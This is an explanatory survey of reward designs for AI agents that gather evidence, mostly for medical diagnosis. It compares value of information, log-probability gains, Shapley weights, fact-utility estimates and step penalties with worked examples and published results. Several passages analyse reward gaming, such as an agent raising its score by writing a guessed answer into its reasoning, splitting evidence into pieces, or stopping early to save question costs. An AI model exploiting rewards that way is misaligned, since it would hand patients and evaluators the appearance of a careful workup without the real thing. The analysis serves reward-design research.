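Evaluators of search systems faced the problem of marginal facts long before anyone trained language models to search. In 2003, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included questions that asked for a definition or a short profile of a person. Ellen Voorhees wrote in her overview of that year's question-answering track that assessors listed facts for each question and labelled each one "vital" if a good answer had to include it, or "okay" if it was acceptable but unnecessary.

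Only vital facts counted towards recall. Each vital or okay fact added 100 characters to the length an answer could reach before its precision score fell. A system could therefore mention okay facts without a penalty, but they couldn't make up for a missing vital fact.

A fact labeled vital gets a weight of 1, and a fact without the label gets a weight of 0. Every list in this section likewise gives a weight of 1 to what is on it and 0 to everything else. When Zhao and colleagues count the names behind a question, they give those names a weight of 1 and everything else on the web a weight of 0. This works because the process that produced the question already determined which names matter. A hospital record isn't written to fit a particular diagnosis, so a list of everything in it gives a weight of 1 to many facts that don't matter.

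For the Bouveret patient, all of the benefit of importance weights comes from shortening the list of facts, at least for the choice between tests. Eight of the twelve facts in the record have a weight above 0. The CT reveals six of the eight, the endoscopy reveals two and the laboratory tests reveal none. If each of the eight counts equally, the CT earns 0.75, the endoscopy 0.25 and the laboratory tests 0, the same values as under criticality recall.

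In the earlier example of a long hospital record, counting only the 16 relevant facts would give 3/16 = 0.19 for the scan and 0 for the blood panel, which is enough to reverse the order of the two tests. Grading those facts from 1 to 3 only widens the gap, raising the scan's reward to 0.28.

The grades matter more when tests return relevant facts of unequal importance. A test that reveals two facts of weight 1 earns a higher reward than a test that reveals one hallmark finding if all relevant facts count the same, but a lower one if the weights apply. Li and colleagues compared a count of the full list with the fully graded reward, so their results don't separate the effect of removing irrelevant facts from the effect of grading the rest. Training another agent on the SIFT reward with every weight above 0 set to 1 would separate the two. If that agent performed as well as one trained with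 the full weights, designers could replace the four-point scale with a simpler judgement about whether each fact is relevant.

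## How else can the value of a fact be measured?

A four-point scale and a yes-or-no label both fix a fact's worth before the agent orders its first test. But what a finding is worth can depend on what the agent already knows and on the decision it faces. Decision theory has a measure that takes account of both, called the value of information, which De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, trace to Howard's work of 1966. It is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding:

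VOI(test) = E[max_a U(a | result)] − max_a U(a)

U(a) is the expected utility of action a given current beliefs, U(a | result) is its expected utility after the result is known, and E is the average over the possible results.

### Informative tests and useful tests

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a blocked bowel, and the surgeon can operate or wait. The utilities below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented.

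| Action | Bowel blocked | Bowel not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 80 | 60 |
| Wait | 40 | 100 |

Without a test, operating has an expected utility of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 and waiting has 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82, so the surgeon should wait. Operating is better only when the chance of a blockage exceeds 50%. A CT scan that always gives the right answer lets the surgeon choose correctly every time, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94. The scan's value is therefore 94 − 82 = 12. The table compares it with two weaker tests.

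| Test | Effect on the chance of a blockage | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Settles it either way | 0.88 bits | 12 |
| Blood test | Falls to 0% in a quarter of patients, rises to 40% in the rest | 0.15 bits | 0 |
| Ultrasound | Rises to 75% in a tenth of patients, falls to 25% in the rest | 0.07 bits | 2 |

The blood test provides more than twice as much information as the ultrasound, but the surgeon will wait regardless of the result, so the test has no value for this decision. The ultrasound changes the decision for one patient in ten and improves that patient's expected outcome by 20 points.

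De Lima and Yang make the same point with a job interview. Asking whether a candidate would relocate and asking whether they prefer coffee to tea can each yield one bit, but the answer about relocating is far more useful to a recruiter. They also point out that an interview may not serve a single decision. A candidate may mention having worked at NASA, which leads to questions nobody planned, and the formula has no utilities to assign to them. An interviewer could instead ask a language model what is worth pursuing, although the 11 models they tested often disagreed.

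A diagnosis usually leads to a decision, but a training run rarely has utilities for every treatment or trustworthy probabilities for every test result. Li and colleagues partly account for the decision by grading abdominal diagnoses by treatment, so distinctions that don't affect treatment don't affect the grade. Most other methods instead measure how much a finding helps to reach the known correct answer, which is easier than measuring the utility of the decision.

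### Progress towards the correct answer

Wang and colleagues call their method Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO). After each turn, a program appends the correct answer to the history and computes how probable the agent's own model finds it. If the answer has L tokens, a_1 to a_L, and h_t is the history after turn t, then

s_t = (1/L) × Σ log π(a_j | h_t, a_1, …, a_{j−1})

r_t = s_t − s_{t−1}

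where r_t is the reward for turn t. The table applies this to the Bouveret patient, with invented probabilities. "Probability" here is the typical (geometric mean) probability of each token in "Bouveret syndrome".

| History so far | Probability | Rise in probability | Reward r_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | 0.02 | | |
| + liver panel | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| + CT | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.30 |
| + endoscopy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.39 |

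The liver panel gets no reward, and no one had to list or score the facts. With the logarithm, the CT gets a larger reward than the endoscopy because it multiplied the probability by ten, while the endoscopy multiplied it by four. The endoscopy would get the larger reward if plain probabilities were used. Wang and colleagues tried both versions, and the logarithm did slightly better. With their larger model, its average score was 60.2, compared with 59.4 for plain probabilities.

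IGPO rescales these rewards within the group, as GRPO does, but separately from the final-answer reward. Each turn then receives the sum of the rescaled rewards from that turn to the end of the episode, so a search with no immediate gain can still get credit for what it led to. The rescaling also subtracts the group's average gain. When that average is positive, a turn with no gain lowers the total, which works like a small penalty for useless tests.

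The agents searched the web to answer factual questions from seven collections. The table gives their average scores for word overlap with the reference answers.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The smaller model gained twice as much from the combination, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its more frequent tied groups. To check whether the agents' reasoning supported their answers, they took questions that both the IGPO and outcome-only agents had answered correctly, removed the final answers and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the rest. It succeeded on 92.0% of the larger IGPO agent's traces and 89.0% of the outcome-only agent's. This is mildly encouraging, though a trace may simply mention the answer earlier.

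Because the history includes the agent's reasoning, the agent can raise the probability of the answer by writing a correct guess there, without finding any new evidence. SIFT avoids this by crediting only facts that come from test results.

The reward also depends on which answer is listed as correct. One training question asked who wrote *Childhood*, which is the title of several books. When the agent found Nathalie Sarraute, a correct answer but not the listed one, it received −0.81. Wang and colleagues found that the IGPO agent did worse than the outcome-only agent on about 3.6% of test questions, which they attribute mainly to ambiguous training questions like this one. Diagnoses have synonyms, so a medical version would need to recognise them.

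Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, handle synonyms by sampling. Their method, InfoReasoner, draws 12 answers with the retrieved evidence and 12 without it, and groups answers that imply each other. The reward is

r = log p(correct group | evidence) − log p(correct group | no evidence)

They preferred this to rewarding any reduction in entropy, because entropy also falls when a model becomes confident of a wrong answer. Suppose an agent considers pancreatitis and Bouveret syndrome equally likely, and the misleading lipase value raises pancreatitis to 95%. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29, so the entropy-based reward is +0.71 bits. The reward based on the correct answer, Bouveret syndrome, is log₂(0.05/0.5) = −3.3 bits. With this reward added, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% on seven question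 sets, compared with 29.9% without it. The 34.6% came from the best of five sizes tried for the added reward, and the other four gave between 30.4% and 32.7%.

Neither method measures the value of information. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the average log gain on the correct answer equals the information gain, so both methods would favour the blood test over the ultrasound in the surgeon's example.

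### Dividing the credit among facts

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, keep a list of atomic facts but derive the weights from a model's probabilities instead of a scorer's judgement. They turned medical exam questions into interviews in which the agent starts with part of the case and questions a simulated patient. The value of a set of facts S is the log-probability of the correct answer given those facts:

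v(S) = log P(correct answer | question, S)

Each fact's weight comes from its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the facts one at a time in some order and noting how much v rises when fact f appears. The Shapley value φ(f) is the average of that rise over all possible orders. Twelve facts have 479 million orders, so the program samples random ones until the estimates settle, and it repeats the calculation as the model changes during training. The reward for a question is the total weight of the facts it adds to the agent's understanding of the patient, where

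w_f = e^φ(f) / Σ e^φ(g), summed over all facts g in the case

The experiments directly compare counting and weighting. The figures are the percentages of questions that an 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly. Training used only MedQA, a set of English-language exam questions, so CMB, a Chinese set, tests how well the skill transfers.

| Version | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.1 | 44.5 |
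| No credit for facts | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| Every fact counts equally | 54.6 | 42.7 |
| Shapley weights | 55.6 | 45.5 |

This is a cleaner test of the weights than Li and colleagues' comparison, because the reward for a correct answer stays in place when the weights are removed. The weights added 1.0 point on MedQA, less than the ±1.3 margin Ding and colleagues give for their score there. On CMB they added 2.8 points, and the version that counted facts equally did worse than the untrained model. These results give some support to weighting, mostly on unfamiliar questions, but they come from one model and the effect is small.

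The formula for the weights may be one reason. A fact with a Shapley value of 0 still gets e^0 = 1 before the division, so irrelevant facts keep some weight. This does little harm in an exam question with few facts, but it would nearly cancel the weighting in an average MIMIC-CDM record, which has 115 irrelevant facts and 16 relevant ones. Shapley values always add up to the total rise in v. If the whole record raised the probability of the diagnosis from 1% to 90%, that total would be log 90 = 4.5, or 0.28 for each relevant fact if they shared it equally. Each relevant fact would then get e^0.28 = 1.32, and the irrelevant facts would together have 84% of the weight, compared with 88% when every fact counts the same. Setting negative Shapley values to 0 and then dividing each value by their sum would avoid the problem.

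### Learning from which attempts succeed

A group of attempts at one question contains evidence about which facts matter, since useful facts should turn up more often in the attempts that succeed. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) builds a reward on this idea. Its agent, FactAgent, writes the facts it takes from each search into a store, and a program groups facts from different trajectories that mean the same thing. If a fact appears in N trajectories, S of them correct, its estimated success rate and its utility are

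P = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1)

V = P − (success rate of the whole group)

The added constants pull P towards one half, so that a single lucky success doesn't give a fact a rate of 100%. Suppose eight workups of the Bouveret patient include three correct ones:

| Fact | Workups that found it | Correct among them | P | Utility V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fistula | 4 | 3 | 0.70 | +0.325 |
| Normal liver panel | 8 | 3 | 0.39 | +0.014 |
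| Raised lipase | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

No scorer had to know that the lipase is misleading. It gets a negative utility because workups that found it usually failed.

The method turns utilities into rewards for single steps by giving each state of the store a potential, Φ = tanh(ΣV), where the sum covers the distinct facts in the store. The reward is the change in Φ from one step to the next. For an agent that finds the liver panel, the fistula and the lipase in that order, the rewards are 0.01, 0.31 and −0.12. A fifth of each reward goes to the search that uncovered the fact and the rest to the step that recorded it.

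Rewards of this kind are called potential-based shaping, and they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. This is guaranteed only if the potential has the same value at the end of every episode. In FactAgent, the final value varies because an agent that finishes with a better store keeps the higher total, so the shaping can change which policy is best.

The constants also have a side effect in tied groups. If all eight trajectories fail, the group's success rate is 0, but P is still 0.5/(N + 1). Every fact then has a positive utility, from 0.06 if all eight found it up to 0.25 if only one did, so the method becomes a counting reward with a bonus for rarity. If all eight succeed, each fact carries a small penalty instead, which discourages surplus evidence.

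On seven question sets, FactAgent with 7 billion parameters gave an exactly correct answer 51.2% of the time, compared with 40.5% when the researchers removed the fact rewards. On questions that require several linked facts, the scores were 45.8% and 31.4%. These gaps probably overstate the benefit of the fact rewards, because FactAgent's unusual format seems to be hard to learn without extra help. Search-R1, an existing agent trained on outcomes alone with the same base model and document collection, scored 43.2%, which is higher than FactAgent without the fact rewards.

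### Two facts that are worthless apart

Some facts are useful only in combination. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the question is where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. One document identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and another gives Bolton as the place where Buzzcocks formed. Together, the two documents raised the probability of the correct answer by more than the sum of their separate effects.

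Gao and Marttinen (2026) designed the reward in *MAVEN* with this problem in mind. Their agent reads a long text and builds a memory of evidence by adding passages, linking pairs of them and dropping any that prove misleading. The memory's value V is the relative fall in the answer's negative log-probability under a separate model, the verifier, which stays fixed during training. V is 0 for an empty memory and close to 1 when the evidence makes the answer nearly certain.

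Suppose fact A and fact B are each worth 0 alone and 0.8 together. The natural ways to assign credit disagree:

- Fixed weights give each fact 0.4 if they split the total equally. An agent that finds A and never finds B still earns 0.4, although it is no closer to the answer.
- Stepwise gain gives A nothing and B the full 0.8, because the value rises only when B arrives.
- Leave-one-out credit asks how much the final value would fall without each fact. Removing either one destroys all of it, so each gets 0.8.

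MAVEN combines the last two. The reward for adding a passage is

0.6 × (stepwise gain, limited to between −0.3 and 0.3) + 0.4 × (leave-one-out credit)

with no leave-one-out credit for a passage that the agent later drops. A earns 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and B earns 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50. The table adds the opposite case, in which either fact alone is worth 0.8 and the other adds nothing to it.

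| Method | Both needed: A, then B | Both needed: only A found | Either is enough: A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Stepwise gain | 0, 0.8 | 0 | 0.8, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| MAVEN | 0.32, 0.50 | 0 | 0.18, 0 |

The last column shows why Ding and colleagues reject leave-one-out credit. A doctor may diagnose appendicitis from a raised white cell count, tenderness in the lower right abdomen and pain when pressure on the abdomen is released. If any two of these findings make the diagnosis likely, removing the third changes little, so leave-one-out credit could give all three almost nothing.

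Shapley values handle both cases sensibly, giving each fact 0.4. But ProMed computes them from the full list and then adds a fact's weight to the reward whenever the agent learns that fact, so its reward behaves like the fixed weights in the table. An agent that finds only A still gets half the credit. SIFT has another problem, because a fact that depends on a second fact doesn't meet its definition of a hallmark finding, so it shouldn't get a 3, however necessary it is.

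IGPO instead credits each turn with the gains that come after it as well as its own, so the turn that found A shares in the 0.8 gain from finding B. A useless liver panel ordered between the two would also share in that gain, whereas MAVEN's leave-one-out term would give the panel nothing.

MAVEN also pays for linking two passages, based on their synergy:

V(all) − V(all without A) − V(all without B) + V(all without either)

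This is 0.8 when both facts are needed. When either is enough it is −0.8, and the agent gets nothing for the link.

On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 after training on outcomes alone and 40.1 when the reward also measured the overlap between the passages it kept and those marked as necessary. MAVEN reached 43.5. The overlap reward is a form of counting that also penalises surplus passages, so counting helped here, but less than MAVEN did. The comparison favours MAVEN in one respect, because Gao and Marttinen removed training questions in which a single passage supplied more than 80% of the value, leaving those where facts depend on one another. It is unclear how often facts depend on one another in diagnosis, and many rare diseases have a single finding that is nearly enough to diagnose them.

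### Information in instalments

Stepwise rewards raise another question, which is whether an agent can earn more by learning the same thing in smaller pieces. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analysed four rewards for changes in belief. In their example, four fair coin flips determine which of sixteen possible worlds is the real one. An agent can learn all four results at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If q is the agent's belief before an update and p its belief after it, the formulas give these totals:

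| Reward for one update | Formula, summed over worlds | Four results at once | Three results in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | p × log₂(p/q) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | size of p − q | 1.88 | 3 |

Under the Hellinger and absolute rewards, the agent does better by choosing to learn strictly less. Each coin flip rules out half of the remaining worlds and moves half of the agent's belief onto the others. This earns 1 under the absolute reward however few worlds are left, while a single update can earn at most 2. The information and Brier rewards don't have this problem because their expected total depends only on the agent's final beliefs, so splitting the route into stages doesn't change it. Viteri and colleagues show that the preference for stages persists when later rewards count for less, as long as each step's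 discount factor is at least 0.9.

A diagnostic agent with a reward of the absolute kind could gain by ordering several minor tests instead of one conclusive scan. IGPO's gains don't create this incentive before rescaling, because they add up to the total change in log-probability. With MAVEN's limit of 0.3, the gains may not add up to the total change. One passage that raises the value by 0.8 counts as 0.3, while three that raise it by 0.2 each count as 0.6 in total. However, MAVEN compares added passages one by one and never sums their rewards over a trajectory, so its agent has less to gain from collecting evidence in pieces.

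### What each measure requires

The choice between these methods depends partly on what a designer has available.

| Method | Known answer | List of facts | Extra work in training | Relies on a model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | No | No | Utilities and the chance of every result | Yes |
| SIFT | Yes | Yes | Scoring each case once, matching facts in every trajectory | No |
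| IGPO | Yes | No | Almost none | Yes, the agent's |
| InfoReasoner | Yes | No | 12 sampled answers for each estimate | Yes, the agent's |
| ProMed | Yes | Yes | Repeated Shapley estimates, checking facts after each question | Yes, the agent's |
| FactAgent | Yes | No | Grouping facts across enough attempts | No |
| MAVEN | Yes | No | Verifier scores for each change to the memory | Yes, the verifier's |

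Every method these researchers trained needs a known answer, so none would work on cases where the diagnosis was never established. The value of information can be calculated without one because it is an expectation over what might be true, but it is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it.

Relying on the agent's own probabilities is riskier for rare diseases than for trivia. A model that has barely learned what Bouveret syndrome is may assign the diagnosis no higher probability after the CT shows the fistula. IGPO would then give the decisive scan no immediate reward, and ProMed would give the fistula little more weight than an irrelevant finding. FactAgent has a related weakness, since it can't identify a decisive fact until some attempts that found it have succeeded. SIFT avoids both problems by having a stronger model score the facts after it is given the diagnosis.

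A stronger verifier could do the same for a reward based on probabilities. Gao and Marttinen found that replacing their 4-billion-parameter verifier with a different 7-billion-parameter one raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score only from 43.5 to 43.7, so the choice may not be critical when both verifiers understand the material. None of these studies compares a diagnostic agent trained on gains in probability with one trained on importance scores from a model like GPT-5.1, so it is unknown which would order better tests.

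## What does surplus evidence cost, and how does the reward decide when the agent stops?

The measures described so far assign a value to a fact. To decide whether to order another test, an agent also has to consider the test's downsides. A needless test uses up a turn, costs the patient money, takes time and often causes discomfort. Its results may also distract the model that makes the diagnosis.

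### Turns, money and discomfort

The easiest effect of surplus evidence to count is lost turns. A SIFT agent can order at most six tests, so a useless blood panel takes up a sixth of the workup. Wasted turns do more harm when one test has to lead to the next. The woman with the portal vein aneurysm needed a scan that showed the widened vein, and then a Doppler scan that few doctors would order before seeing the first result. For the man with Bouveret syndrome, the CT and the endoscopy reveal every fact with a weight above 0, so an agent could waste four tests and still find them all.

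SIFT's step penalty barely reflects the burden of a test on the patient. Every step carries the same penalty of 1/140, whether the agent requests a physical examination or a colonoscopy on a six-week-old infant. LA-CDM, a system by Bani-Harouni and colleagues that was also trained on MIMIC-CDM cases, includes test costs in its reward. But as Li and colleagues point out, its agent chooses from a fixed menu of tests. A designer can assign a cost to each test on a menu in advance, but SIFT's agent can write down any test it likes, so its reward would need a way to assign a cost to each request as it came.

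### Does irrelevant evidence mislead the diagnostician?

Plenty of evidence shows that irrelevant text can harm a language model's answers, and papers such as *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) study how this happens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, cites experiments in which one irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by up to 30%, and passages that resembled the question did more harm. Performance can also fall as inputs get longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points on the longer ones. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), performance fell even when the added text was only blank space.

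This suggests an agent should avoid surplus facts even if they are free. However, Li and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 with each patient's full record in its prompt suggest the opposite.

| Condition | Rare diseases | MIMIC-CDM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, full record | 0.543 | 0.680 |
| GPT-5.1, ordering its own tests | 0.407 | 0.577 |
| Kimi-K2.5 with SIFT, the best interactive agent | 0.424 | 0.613 |

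About 88% of the facts in a MIMIC-CDM record are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but GPT-5.1 did better with the whole record than any agent did with the facts it selected. The benefit of the evidence the agents missed outweighed any harm from the irrelevant facts.

That doesn't mean the harm is zero. Measuring it would require giving GPT-5.1 the same records without the irrelevant facts, which Li and colleagues didn't do. The full record also has advantages unrelated to the number of facts. It includes the patient's history, and a published case report may describe the treatment as well. The Bouveret record, for example, mentions a failed attempt to break up the stone, which reveals that there was one. An average can also hide changes in both directions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that overall accuracy can stay stable while irrelevant context flips individual predictions.

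Still, the result is less surprising than the long-context experiments suggest, because a record with 131 short facts probably fills a few thousand tokens, far below the lengths at which those models struggled. The diagnostician's ability also matters. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 lost less accuracy than two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. So GPT-5.1's tolerance of surplus evidence may not extend to Qwen3-32B, which has to read its own test results when it makes the diagnosis.

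A needless test can do more damage if the simulator makes up its result. One MIMIC-CDM patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The patient's record contained an MRI scan of the bile ducts but no CT. In four runs the agent ordered a CT anyway. The simulator declined once and invented a result three times. Two of the invented reports stated that there were no gallstones, and in both of those runs the agent got the diagnosis wrong. This harm comes more from the simulator than from testing, but it accounts for an unknown part of the gap between the interactive agents and the full record.

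For a strong diagnostician and a record of this size, the main drawback of surplus facts may be that finding them uses up turns. This fits the regression on the four agents' workups, where irrelevant facts seemed to do harm mainly by taking the place of decisive ones.

### The stopping rule in SIFT's reward

Suppose a SIFT agent already has enough evidence to make the correct diagnosis and is considering one more test. If the record has a total weight of W and the test would reveal new facts with a combined weight of w, ordering it changes the reward by

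w/W − λ/T = w/W − 1/140

when η, the credit for evidence after a wrong diagnosis, is 0. The test therefore raises the reward if w is greater than W/140.

For the Bouveret record, with its total weight of 16, the threshold is 0.11, so even a fact of weight 1 justifies another step. If an agent had already seen the fistula and the stone, a further procedure that revealed only the ulcer around the stone would still add 0.0625 to the reward and subtract 0.0071 for the extra step. The agent doesn't need to be sure what a test will show, because a 12% chance of revealing one fact of weight 1 is enough to make the test worth ordering.

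Weighting thus removes the incentive to collect irrelevant facts, but the agent still has an incentive to collect weak corroboration after the diagnosis is settled. It has no reason to stop until it has found nearly everything with a weight above 0, the remaining tests are very unlikely to reveal any more, or it runs out of turns.

The step penalty does somewhat discourage tests that reveal nothing. If every trajectory in a group is correct and has found the same evidence, their rewards differ only by the penalty, so the shorter ones get clearly positive advantages. If a longer one has found an extra fact of weight 1, it usually gets a higher advantage than the shorter ones.

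No single larger penalty would be the right remedy for every record, because the value of a fact depends on W. The table gives the smallest new weight that would justify one more test.

| Total weight of the record | λ = 0.05 (SIFT) | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 2.29 |
| 48 | 0.34 | 3.43 |

With λ = 0.5, the agent would skip a fact of weight 1 in the Bouveret record and still pursue one of weight 2, which seems about right. In a record with a total weight of 48, the same penalty would discourage a test that revealed a hallmark finding. Rewards based on the probability of the answer avoid this problem. Under IGPO, a test that raises the probability of the correct diagnosis from 95% to 97% earns 0.02 before rescaling, however many supporting facts it returns.

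The prompt for the MIMIC-CDM cases instructs the agent to diagnose once further testing is unlikely to change its assessment much, which is a different stopping rule from the reward's. Training on the reward could gradually override that instruction. Li and colleagues don't report how many tests their agents ordered, so it is unclear whether the agents kept testing after they had their answer. A little corroboration does have some value, since an agent in training can't be sure its diagnosis is correct. But a fact's weight doesn't depend on how uncertain the agent is, so the reward for corroboration is as large in an obvious case as in a doubtful one.

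### Three simulated clinics with a known best policy

We can only tell whether an agent stops too early or too late if we know when it should have stopped. Real patient records don't include this information. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built three simulated tasks where they could calculate the right stopping point exactly.

- In refill triage, the agent decides whether to renew a prescription. It can ask about 12 findings and has five possible decisions.
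- In diagnostics, the agent assesses chest or abdominal pain. It can ask about 18 findings and has five decisions, including emergency treatment.
- In titration, the agent chooses one of three doses of a blood thinner, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding. It can ask about six findings.

Each patient has a hidden level of risk and a fixed set of findings, each of them present or absent. The reward is

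R = U − 0.03 × n

where U is the utility of the agent's decision for a patient at that level of risk and n is the number of questions. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Because Murphy and Saenz set all the probabilities and utilities themselves, they could compute the optimal policy, which they call the oracle. It asks another question only when the answer is expected to improve the decision by more than 0.03, so it stops according to the value of information.

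They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO and three kinds of reward:

- Outcome-only training uses R as it stands.
- Entropy credit adds k times the total fall in entropy about the patient's level of risk, which rewards each question for the uncertainty it removes.
- Decoupled training alternates between two phases. In one, the agent may only ask questions, and its reward depends on how well the answers reveal the patient's risk. In the other, it makes a decision from those answers and gets the utility of that decision.

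The entropy credit and the phase rewards applied only in training. Murphy and Saenz scored every agent on R, with 12 attempts at each of 60 new patients per task. The table shows the results for diagnostics, where the oracle asks 3.9 questions on average. "Near-optimal" is the share of the 35 moderate-risk patients for whom at least one of the 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle. The last column adds the question costs back to the average value, so it reflects only decision quality.

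| Training | Questions | Average value | High-risk value | Near-optimal, moderate risk | Value before question costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.26 | 0.326 |
| Outcome only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.38 | 0.340 |
| Entropy credit (k = 0.2) | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.67 | 0.375 |
| Decoupled, step 40 | 4.4 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 0.63 | 0.461 |
| Decoupled, step 60 (final) | 5.0 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.74 | 0.454 |

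Outcome-only training raised the average value, but about 60% of the gain came from asking fewer questions. The agent's decisions hardly improved, and its results for high-risk patients got worse. One such patient had abdominal pain and needed emergency treatment. The oracle asks four questions, orders the treatment and scores 0.83. In half of its attempts, the outcome-trained agent asked one question, admitted the patient and scored 0.17. Asking three more questions would have lowered the score by 0.09, but the better decision would have added 0.75.

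The agent had little incentive to learn this during training because such patients are rare. If one patient in 30 is like this one, asking everybody three more questions lowers the average reward per patient by 0.09, while better decisions in the emergencies raise it by only about 0.025. The oracle avoids this trade-off by asking more only when the early answers are worrying, but that policy is harder to learn than asking one question and choosing a middling decision.

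Murphy and Saenz note that only 2 of the 60 diagnostics patients were high-risk, so the apparent differences between agents in the high-risk figures could easily come from one patient. The 35 moderate-risk patients are better evidence. Entropy credit did much better on them than outcome-only training, with 0.67 against 0.38, averaged over three training runs. That gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive with so few runs, and the gap in average value is only about 1.3 standard errors. The decoupled agent had one run, and Murphy and Saenz picked its step-40 version for its results on the test patients, so that row is too favourable.

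The decoupled agent made by far the best decisions, but it asked more questions, many of them to patients who were fine. Among low-risk patients, the near-optimal share fell from 0.48 to 0.04. The ranking therefore depends on the penalty per question. At 0.03, the final decoupled agent scores slightly below the agent with entropy credit, but it would score higher if the penalty were below about 0.027.

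The titration task shows how sensitive the stopping point is to the size of the credit. A useful question in this task lowers entropy by about 0.33 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so it receives a credit of about 0.33 × k. The oracle asks 2.8 questions on average.

| k | Credit for a useful question | Questions | Patients asked only one question | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 2.8 | 74% | −0.022 |
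| 0 (outcome only) | 0 | 1.4 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 1.2 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.7 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.1 | 31% | −0.091 |

The agent asked as many questions as the oracle when the credit roughly cancelled the penalty of 0.03. At twice that credit, it asked too many. In SIFT, a fact of weight 1 in the Bouveret record earns almost nine times the step penalty, so by this standard SIFT strongly favours more testing. The comparison is loose because SIFT gives credit only for a relevant finding and has a tighter turn limit. The right ratio also varies by task, since a k of 0.2 caused too many questions in titration but left the diagnostics agent well short of the oracle.

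Matching the oracle's number of questions didn't produce the best average value here. Asking questions can add little value in this task, because the oracle beats the best fixed decision by only 0.075, compared with 0.161 in diagnostics. For the six patients at high risk of clots, the average value rose from 0.396 before training to 0.627 with outcome-only training and 0.825 with k = 0.03, even though these two agents asked the fewest questions. Murphy and Saenz found that the outcome-only agent had become more aggressive on little information, which helps patients who need strong treatment but doesn't involve judging which patients those are.

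### Too many tests or too few?

Murphy and Saenz observed agents committing too early, while Li and colleagues expect the opposite, that a reward for accuracy alone will make agents gather evidence indiscriminately. Both may be right about their own settings, so the differences between those settings are worth checking.

The most obvious difference is the penalty for asking a question. The accuracy reward that Li and colleagues criticise has no step penalty, so an extra test might help and deducts nothing. In Murphy and Saenz's tasks, dropping a question always saves 0.03. The titration results support this explanation, because the number of questions rose from 1.2 to 4.1 as the credit outgrew the penalty. The penalty can only be part of the explanation, though, because the oracle faces the same 0.03 and asks 3.9 questions in diagnostics, about twice as many as the outcome-trained agent.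 The outcome-trained agent asked too few questions because it had failed to learn how useful the answers were.

The starting model could also matter, because GRPO can reinforce thorough workups only if the model sometimes produces them, and MedGemma-4B asked only 2.5 questions before training. The refill task tests this, because Murphy and Saenz first trained the model for that task on 800 examples of careful questioning and then applied reinforcement learning.

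| Training | Questions | Average value | High-risk value (7 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 0.386 | 0.151 |
| Supervised examples | 2.8 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| Examples, then outcome only | 1.3 | 0.431 | 0.032 |
| Examples, then entropy credit | 1.6 | 0.415 | 0.043 |

The agent started out careful, but outcome-only training still cut the number of questions it asked by more than half. Entropy credit only delayed the decline. At an early checkpoint, the high-risk value was still 0.205 with the credit, compared with −0.007 without it.

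Reinforcement learning didn't fix an agent that started out careless either. In another diagnostics experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk patients from the supervised examples. The resulting agent scored −0.285 on the 14 high-risk patients in a larger test set of 200. Entropy credit raised this score to 0.092 and decoupled training raised it to 0.040, as the agents made fewer terrible decisions. But the agents also almost stopped producing good workups. The share of high-risk patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts was near-optimal fell from 100% to 14% with entropy credit and 36% with decoupled training.

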